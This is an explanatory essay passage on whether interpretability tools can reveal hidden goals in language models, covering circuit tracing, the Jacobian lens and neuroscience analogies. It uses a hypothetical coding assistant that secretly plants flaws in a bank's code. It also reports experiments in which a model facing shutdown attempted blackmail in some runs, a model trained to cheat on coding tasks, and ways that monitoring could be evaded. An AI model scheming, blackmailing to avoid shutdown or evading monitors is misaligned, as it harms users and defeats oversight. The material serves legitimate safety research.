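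Self-repair can make ablation misleading. The circuit for this task includes three attention components that copy the right name to the output, and eight backups that can take over when researchers disable them. Suppose the main components add 3 points to the model's preference for "Mary", and the backups restore 2 points when the main ones are disabled. Ablation would then show a loss of only 1 point, making the main components look unimportant. Similarly, the coding assistant might keep writing flawed programs after an auditor removed its "insecure code" feature, even if that feature had been causing the flaws.

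Steering can have the opposite problem of making a feature look more important than it is. If a feature's strength never rises above 5 on real text and a researcher sets it to 50, the later layers receive activations unlike any they normally process. Paulo and colleagues point out that strong enough steering makes almost any feature look easy to interpret, because it forces the model to produce the same few words. They recommend comparing features only when the interventions change the model's predictions by the same amount.

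An intervention might also activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that has no effect on ordinary inputs. An auditor could steer the coding assistant into writing insecure code through such a pathway and conclude that the feature causes the flaws in the bank's software. But if the bank's requests never activate that pathway, something else caused the flaws.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

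Even if every test works as intended, more than one explanation may pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

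The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that reproduced its answers perfectly. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. There are so many because the same neuron can fit several descriptions. For example, suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron detects that at least one input is 1 if any value above 0 counts as "on", but that both are 1 if only values above 1 count. Either interpretation is valid as long as the rest of the circuit can be described in a way that is consistent with it.

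Interventions also failed to single out one explanation. The researchers took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps, even when the neurons' values were changed. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

In further experiments, the number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Language models are very large and learn many tasks, so it is hard to tell which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but want anyone who believes this to show why.

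*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that works. But an auditor who wants to know why the coding assistant writes flawed programs needs an explanation whose steps match the model's.

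Sometimes a new test can separate rival explanations. The flaws might come from the bank's name or from the outdated code in the bank's files. If every test request contains both, the outputs can't show which explanation is right, but the auditor could remove the name from some requests and the old code from others. In the XOR network, no extra input would have helped, because two inputs have only four combinations and every explanation already fitted all four.

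## From concepts to goals and plans

Even a correctly labelled feature that affects the output doesn't show what a model is trying to do. A harmless coding assistant also needs a "fraud" feature, so an auditor who sees it activate learns little beyond the subject of the computation. To find out whether the assistant intends to commit fraud, the auditor would need to know how the assistant is using the concept.

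### Concepts, beliefs, goals and plans

A proposition such as "this program has a security flaw" can be true or false, unlike a concept such as "security flaw". A system can believe a proposition, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these relations propositional attitudes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) argues that AI safety depends on knowing a system's propositional attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model that believes a war has started is also very different from one that has a war as its goal, though both represent the same event.

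For the coding assistant, the differences look like this:

| What the assistant might do | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Represent a concept | Security flaws | A feature activates whenever flaws are the topic |
| Believe a proposition | "This program has a flaw" | Activations differ between flawed and sound programs, and changing them changes the assistant's answers |
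| Have a goal | The bank's software should have a flaw | The assistant finds another way to add a flaw when someone blocks the usual one |
| Act on a plan | Write a harmless-looking function now and exploit it later | Disrupting the early step changes the later code |

To judge whether a system has a goal, we can use a principle that Chalmers takes from the philosophy of mind. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. By this standard, one flawed program is poor evidence of a goal, because an assistant that had only picked up bad habits from the bank's old files would write the same program.

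Some attitudes are also dormant most of the time. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. According to Chalmers, a neural network's active attitudes would be in its activations and its dormant ones in its weights. An auditor who recorded the assistant's activations only while it served other customers might therefore find no trace of a goal about the bank.

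None of this requires a model to have a mind. A thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70, and describing it this way helps predict what it will do. For Chalmers, beliefs and goals in this broad sense would be enough.

### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a second system would take in the details of a model's computation and list the model's attitudes over time. In his example of a chess program, the log would record the goal of winning, then 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A catalogue of concepts might show only that features for chess, queens and winning were active.

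A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" and endlessly many similar statements. A log could instead include only currently active attitudes, or only those that match a search. Chalmers also suggests recording which earlier attitudes led to each later one, which would help an auditor find out why the assistant wrote a flaw.

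Existing methods produce parts of such a log. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and built a probe to detect whether a square held a black piece. When they changed the activations so that the probe detected a white piece, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network has something like a belief about the square. But the researchers needed a separate probe for every proposition. They also had to know the true state of the board to train each probe, and few questions about a deployed model have such clear answers.

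Sparse autoencoder features mostly represent concepts, and Chalmers rules out a separate feature for every proposition. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often inaccurate and incomplete. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades and warns that even a good log would not guarantee safety, because a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it.

### The objection that deception is spread out

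A log of goals would be easier to build if each goal had its own place in the network. In the 2023 debate *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie suggested that deception could be so diffuse that no single part of a model is deceptive by itself. In the coding assistant, one feature might recognise the bank's name, another might store an outdated way of checking passwords, and a third might match the style of a customer's existing code. All three are useful, but together they could produce the flaw.

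A probe might still detect such a combination. Suppose each of these three features has a strength of 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, and the assistant writes the flaw only when all three are active. Their strengths then add up to 3 on the tampered requests and to no more than 2 on any other. A probe that flags totals above 2.5 would catch every tampered request and no others. The sum of three directions is itself a direction, so a behaviour can depend on several harmless features and still have a direction that tracks it.

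Other combinations have no such direction. Suppose the flaw appears when exactly one of two features is active. A probe that adds the features' weighted strengths would have to exceed its threshold when either feature is active alone. When neither is active, the sum is zero, so the threshold can't be negative without causing a false alarm. But then the sum also exceeds the threshold when both features are active, which causes a false alarm there. A more complex probe could avoid this, but the auditor would need examples of the flaw to train either probe.

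Bushnaq, by contrast, thought researchers could divide a network's computation into parts that hardly affect one another without knowing in advance what those parts would be. He declined to explain how because he considered the details dangerous to publish.

Since then, researchers have found that some dispositions roughly follow a single direction. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for directions for malice, flattery and making things up. They gave a model instructions that encouraged one of these traits and instructions that discouraged it, averaged the activations over each set of answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the resulting direction to the activations strengthened the trait. Measuring how far the activations pointed in that direction before the model began to answer also helped predict how strongly the answer would show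 the trait.

Persona vectors show that an auditor could monitor some traits with a single number. They don't refute Segerie's objection, because subtracting two averages gives a direction even when a trait depends on many separate parts. But to find the direction, researchers had to name the trait and get the model to display it, which an auditor could not do for an unknown plot against one bank.

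A direction for a trait also isn't a goal. Chalmers makes a similar point about a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which activates when the model flatters someone. People can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may track a habit rather than a goal.

### How circuit tracing works

To find a plan, researchers need to see how one internal step leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic developed for this. It works as follows:

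1. Replace the MLPs. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Putting these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model.
2. Correct the replacement for one prompt. At each layer and token, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at the values they had in the original model. The two models now give identical outputs for this prompt.
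3. Measure the connections. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of each connection is the activation of the earlier node multiplied by the weight that links it to the later one.
4. Remove the minor parts. Software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent.
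5. Group the remaining features by hand and label the groups.
6. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error terms guarantee identical outputs in step 2, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. Without the error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only 50 percent of cases. The researchers excluded the easiest predictions from this test.

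In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, using 30 million features. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a Texas feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes −0.2, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 3.

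The researchers tested the graph by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features found with a similar question about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a shortcut that skipped this step.

Their study of rhyming poems comes closer to showing a plan. They gave Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph linked "rabbit" to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". This suggests that Haiku had possible rhymes before it wrote the line, rather than looking for one at the end. The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This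 changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The model had therefore represented a word it would write later, and that representation affected what it went on to write. This fits the description of a plan in the table above, but the plan covers one line of verse. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder had missed planned words in the other poems or the model had not planned any.

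### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and Gurnee's team got "satisfying insight" from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in these they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is the error terms. They affect later features, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so a path traced back to an error term ends there. Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku refusing a request for password-stealing software that was written with scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. A hidden trigger may be as unlike the transcoder's training text as those scrambled words were, in which case the graph would be least informative about the requests that matter most to an auditor.

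The graphs also take attention patterns as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the "B" in the question but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

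Standard graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains what the model did. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why it makes up an answer, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. The coding assistant might fail to warn the bank because something suppressed a feature for reporting flaws, and the graph would not show that feature.

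The features left in the graph can be hard to label correctly. Even with simple addition, the researchers at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They expected distinguishing dozens of features connected with refusal to be much harder.

They also changed features in both the corrected replacement and the original model to see whether the effects matched. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. Long chains of reasoning, such as elaborate plans, are therefore harder to confirm than short ones.

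### Reading activations with the model's own vocabulary

Anthropic's Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns a set of activations into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Unlike circuit tracing, it doesn't require a large dictionary of features that people have to interpret.

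At the last layer, a model multiplies its activations by a table of weights to give each token in the vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to earlier layers. It often produces nonsense there, because early layers don't use the same directions as the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates between them. For each layer, researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would affect the final activations at the same token and all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts, which removes what is specific to any one prompt and leaves what the activations generally dispose the model to say. With h for the activations, J for the table of averaged effects and W for the model's own output table, the readout is:

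word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Norm rescales the translated activations, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.

The lens can reveal steps that a model doesn't write down. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the readout showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". To test whether such words affect the model's answers, they asked it to think of a sport and found "soccer" in the readout just before it answered. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 percent of the time.

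### Whether the lens can reveal intent

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readout, along with "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so an auditor who treated "blackmail" in the readout as proof of intent would have been wrong every time.

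The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words suggesting a test. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs and still refused in the rest, often on ethical grounds. The lens had identified one reason for the model's good behaviour, and removing those directions exposed a tendency that the original runs had not revealed.

Another experiment used a model that earlier researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When asked for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the model produced readouts such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud", while a normal model's readouts were about code and requests. Such readouts could help detect bad intent, but they may reflect what a model has read as well as what it is disposed to do. The words were already prominent earlier in training, when the model had only read documents describing the cheating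 and had not yet been rewarded for it.

The lens is also relevant to the objection that dispositions are spread out. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and on a test of whether it would admit to having faked a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 directions for words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Most of the improvement on this test therefore depended on many directions, which researchers could identify and remove together. On a second test, removing a similar group of directions reversed only part of the improvement.

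### How the lens goes wrong

The Jacobian lens produces a list of separate words, so it has the limitation that Chalmers described for concepts. "Bank", "flaw" and "hide" could mean that the assistant is hiding a flaw from the bank or that it has noticed someone else doing so. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research that found a model uses the same direction for an emotion whether the user, a fictional character or the model's own persona has it, so an auditor can't assume that "panic" in a readout refers to the model.

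A word can also appear in the readout because the model was told to avoid it. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept, it showed up more often than when they gave no instruction. Just mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as asking the model to concentrate on it.

Other thoughts may not appear in the readout. The basic lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The lens also describes only a part of the activations that accounts for no more than a tenth of their variance, and models can do routine tasks, such as parsing text, without using that part. The researchers acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it too, so a readout with nothing suspicious in it doesn't rule out a harmful goal.

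Readouts from roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly unintelligible. *R-lens* makes them clearer by changing how the calculation traces effects back through the network, and it finds some concepts that the original lens misses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further improvement, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table of effects for each, and combines the tables, mostly discarding the clusters with poor readouts. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, though they present the work as preliminary.

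Attempts by others to reproduce the original results have had mixed success. Anthropic published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues and by Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on an open model. *J-Lens*, a small replication attempt on GPT-2, found that the older logit lens did better at every layer tested. However, it built the lens from at most 150 text samples and used a far weaker model, so its result may only show that the method needs more data or a more capable model. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic also requested, the lens will probably be useful mainly for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour that auditors can then test.

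### Descriptions in sentences

Unlike a list of words, a sentence can show how concepts fit together. Barez and colleagues cover two methods that use language models to put activations into words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a new prompt to get the model to describe it. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations. The natural language autoencoders described earlier produce full descriptions without anyone supplying the right answers.

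In principle, any of these methods could produce a statement that the assistant "wants to hide a flaw from the bank", which is close to an entry in Chalmers's log. But Gurnee and colleagues consider invented descriptions a greater risk with these methods than with their lens, and the methods also take more compute to run.

Researchers can check a model's reports by planting a concept in its activations and seeing whether the model names it. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while it read the message. The model named the right concept in most trials. When they switched off the 1 percent of attention components that seemed to pass such concepts between tokens, the success rate fell from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components did not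 lower the rate. The model's answers therefore depended on the planted activation.

This test covers single concepts. To check a report about a goal in the same way, researchers would need a model whose goal they already knew, and they would have to make sure the describing model could not guess that goal from the text alone.

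## What maps of the brain have and have not explained

Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to explain what the brain does from maps of its parts. Some make connectomes, which are maps of the connections between nerve cells. Others make concept maps, which show where the brain becomes active when a person hears a word or thinks about something. A connectome is a little like a model's weights, and a concept map a little like a catalogue of its features. How well these maps have worked gives some idea of what an auditor could expect from a map of a language model.

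### The worm's wiring and its signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) used electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm to work out how these neurons connect. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes the result as the first complete set of an animal's synaptic connections, the contacts through which one neuron passes signals to another.

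A wiring diagram does not always show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites the next neuron or inhibits it. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly by using light to activate one neuron at a time in living worms and recording which others responded. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 6 percent of the tested pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response.

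The researchers compared these measurements with a simulation based on the wiring diagram. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more, but its predictions across all pairs were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. The researchers then adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to get the best predictions, without adding any new connections. The predictions improved but were still poor, which suggested that the diagram lacked some connections.

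Some of the missing signals bypass synapses, because neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. When the researchers activated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded strongly, although no response was predicted from the wiring. In mutant worms that could not release many of these chemicals normally, the responses were weaker or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

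Part of the mismatch may have other causes. The simulation relied on assumptions about how neurons behave, and the genetically altered worms moved much more slowly than normal ones. But many directly wired pairs of neurons showed no sign of a functional connection, and that result doesn't depend on the simulation. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) also found that the groups of neurons in a wiring-based model differed from those in the measured signals. That model also leaves out the drifting chemicals.

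An auditor's map of a model could have a gap like the one in the worm's wiring diagram, which contained no record of the chemicals that drift between neurons. Anthropic's first attribution graphs had such a gap because they left attention unexplained. Unlike the chemicals, though, the attention computation was fully recorded, so Anthropic's researchers could add it later.

### What the fly's wiring predicted

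The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. In 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* presented a map of a whole adult fly brain. The version described by *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* has 139,255 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier version of the map into a simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The map supplied the number of synapses between neurons, and software predicted which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The researchers had only one number left to choose, the effect of a single synapse.

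The researchers tested the simulation on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the prediction depended on the real wiring.

They then used the simulation to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, and checked by activating each type in living flies:

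| | Proboscis extended | No extension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted extension | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Simulation predicted no extension | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The simulation predicted correctly for 95 percent of the types, but it missed 4 of the 14 that cause extension (29 percent). An auditor could largely trust its positive predictions but would have to be more careful with its negative ones.

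Some of the simulation's errors have likely explanations. All its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent one changes nothing. In a real fly, inhibiting that neuron could free others that it normally suppresses. The simulation's predictions were also wrong for another type of neuron, which seems to depend on signalling chemicals that the model leaves out, much like those in the worm.

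In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 simulated neurons of 64 types, connected as in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The wiring left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron reacts. The researchers set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without recordings of neural activity from flies.

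The trained networks agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. Networks with the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers could still predict this, but were poor at predicting which direction of motion a neuron prefers. Networks trained on the task with only a coarse version of the wiring also predicted activity poorly.

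The method therefore needed both the detailed wiring and a good guess about the circuit's purpose. An auditor of a language model has the equivalent of all 734 missing numbers, because the weights are known exactly. But the auditor may not know the purpose, since a hidden goal is one that nobody has told the auditor about. Researchers can propose a purpose from wiring alone. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) did this for six types of neuron that may help flies see shapes, and presented the proposals as predictions for later experiments to test.

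### Larger maps and how complete they are

In 1979, Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of "asking for the impossible". Bae, Baptiste and colleagues came close in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). They recorded about 76,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same piece of its brain. The resulting map has more than 200,000 cells and about 524 million synapses. Studies based on it found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another, both within and between areas of the visual cortex.

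The map is far from finished. In samples checked by hand, software found 89 percent of the synapses, and 96 percent of those it reported were real. Software also makes mistakes when it traces axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. By September 2024, people had corrected the axons of 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 neurons that had been separated from their neighbours.

Two fly maps from 2026 cover the nerve cord as well as the brain. The map of the male fly has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Januszewski and Jain report in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that it has 125 million connections, and they call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. They add that mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is not yet possible.

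The female map shows why an auditor should ask what "complete" refers to. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) proofread nearly all of the expected neurons, but only 18 percent of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides. They still found a clear overall pattern, in which the neurons that control a body part get their strongest influences mostly from sensory neurons in the same part. Longer connections coordinate these local loops, so no single centre has to direct every movement. The researchers calculated these influences from the wiring rather than measuring them, so the worm results are a reason for some caution.

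Fly maps also have an advantage over dictionaries of features, because a biologist who labels a type of neuron in one fly can usually find it again in the next. Bates and colleagues matched about 93 percent of the neurons in the central brain and nerve cord to cell types already described by other researchers. By contrast, two dictionaries trained on the same language model may share fewer than half of their features.

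This makes it possible to compare whole maps. According to the MRC LMB account, just under 5 percent of neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes. These neurons are concentrated in regions associated with decisions and control of behaviour. An auditor might similarly compare maps of a model before and after a stage of training, which would be much easier if the entries stayed the same.

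### Maps of meaning in the cortex

Huth and colleagues published the best-known concept map of the brain in 2016. They scanned people listening to stories with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood flow and oxygen. According to *Linking Neural and Symbolic Representation and Processing of Conceptual Structures*, the map sorts words into 12 groups by meaning and divides the cortex into 77 areas on the left and 63 on the right. Most groups appear in several areas. *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings* notes that the map showed meaning represented mainly on both sides of the brain, not just the left.

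Recordings from individual neurons give a more detailed picture. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) reports recordings from the prefrontal cortex of people listening to sentences and stories. Some neurons responded selectively to particular meanings, and the activity of groups of them predicted the broad category of the word a person was hearing. But a neuron's response to a word also depended on the sentence around it, so a researcher who labelled the neuron from a list of single words could be wrong about what it does in a conversation.

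### From an active region to a mental state

A concept map shows, for example, which regions become active when people hear about food. Activity in a "food" region does not establish that someone is thinking about food, because individual neural systems are not uniquely associated with specific cognitive functions, as Méloux and colleagues note. Researchers call inferring the thought from the activity reverse inference, and the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned against it in 2006.

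Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The probability that someone is lying, given that a region is active, is:

P(lie | active) = P(active | lie) × P(lie) / P(active)

Suppose the region is active during 80 percent of lies and 30 percent of truthful answers, and that one answer in ten is a lie. Then 8 percent of all answers are lies with the region active (0.8 × 0.1), and 27 percent are truthful answers with the region active (0.3 × 0.9). The probability of a lie when the region is active is therefore 0.08 / 0.35, or about 23 percent. If the region were active during only 1 percent of truthful answers, the probability would be about 90 percent. The map's finding that lies activate the region is the same in both cases.

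The same calculation applies to readouts from a language model. The word "blackmail" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's readout did not mean that the model would attempt blackmail. To use such a readout as evidence of intent, an auditor would need to know how often it appears in models without that intent.

### Brain scans as evidence in court

Courts have had to decide whether a brain scan can show what someone was thinking. In United States v. Semrau, a Tennessee psychologist accused of health-care fraud offered fMRI scans as evidence that he had told the truth about his billing. A lie-detection company had scanned him while he answered questions about it. The trial court excluded the evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2012.

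The courts objected that nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory and that scientists had not generally accepted it for real cases. Experimenters had mostly tested it on volunteers they had told to lie, and lying on instruction is very different from lying to avoid prison. One of the psychologist's three scans had also indicated deception. The company's expert could say only whether the psychologist's answers were truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was.

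This is probably the closest precedent for using a map of a model's concepts as evidence that the model is honest. A probe for deception could have the same weakness if researchers trained it on models they had instructed to lie. It might work very well on those models but have an unknown error rate on a model that deceives people without being told to. The court found only that the evidence for this use was not good enough, not that brain scans can never detect lies.

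### The dead salmon and the random network

Some brain-imaging findings had a simpler flaw. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed related to the emotions in the photographs.

An MRI analysis divides the brain into many small blocks and tests each one separately. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 10,000 blocks with no real response will produce about 500. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests, but many did not. Méloux and colleagues describe further problems that neuroscientists found later, including small samples and research groups reaching different results from the same data.

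They also produced an equivalent of the salmon result in a language model. They took BERT, an early language model, replaced its weights with random numbers and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations appeared related to whether a review was positive or negative. A probe trained on the activations could also predict this better than chance, even though the randomized model had learned nothing.

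The usual correction would remove the false correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the probe. The probe picks up real information about the input text, as did the dictionaries that Heap and colleagues trained on random models, but this doesn't show that the network had worked out the reviewer's opinion. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and reporting how much better the trained model does. In their tests of probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made other effects look much smaller.

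AI researchers can do this check much more easily than neuroscientists, who cannot scramble the connections in a living brain and restart it. Shiu and colleagues could scramble the fly's connections only in simulation.

### A microprocessor examined like a brain

But better statistics might not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and built a simulation of all 3,510 of its main transistors, the tiny switches it uses to compute.

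The researchers treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor and wire without error, and change any of them. A good explanation would have described how the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs the operation and stores the result. It would also have shown how transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form the unit that does arithmetic.

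To imitate a brain injury, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,560 transistors, this stopped all three games; for 200, it stopped two; and for 186, it stopped only one. These 186 perform simple operations that many programs could use, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might mistakenly conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors". A different set of games would probably have given a different list.

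The other methods gave results that were just as easy to misread:

| Method | What it returned | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors that closely tracked brightness | The five examples had no direct role in setting it |
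| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong patterns across many | Very simple interactions can produce such patterns |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms similar to brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some real influences between parts of the chip | Other influences were missing or wrong |
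| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | The signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

Each of these results contained some real information about the chip. It does have a clock, and disabling the transistors did stop the games. But the methods did not show how the operations fit together, and Jonas and Kording could not work that out from the results alone.

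"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that controlling the exact code the chip was running would have helped. The researchers could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, and then disabled transistors. With a better theory, they would have known to look for adders. They also wanted methods that search for structure at several levels, from single parts up to whole units.

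The experiment is a limited guide to brains or language models. A small team designed the chip, whereas evolution produced brains and training produces neural networks. The researchers also simulated only the start of each game and used fairly traditional methods. In a living brain, it is hard to tell whether methods fail because researchers have too little access or because the methods are inadequate. Here the researchers had nearly perfect access to the chip, so poor access cannot explain the failure.

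### Whether a trained network has a short explanation

There may be no theory of a trained network as neat as a chip's design. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people usually understand something when they can describe it briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for the board game Go. Any short list would leave out rules that make a large difference to how well someone plays.

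Neural networks that recognise images may be more like Go. Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person could not understand even the compressed versions. So even if Lucius Bushnaq is right that a network must have a description shorter than its weights, his argument could be little help to an auditor.

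Lillicrap and Kording think neural networks are hard to explain because the world they learn about is complicated. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often carry them. These facts can't be worked out from a general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. Language models store an enormous number of such facts, which suggests that a full explanation of a model would be very long.

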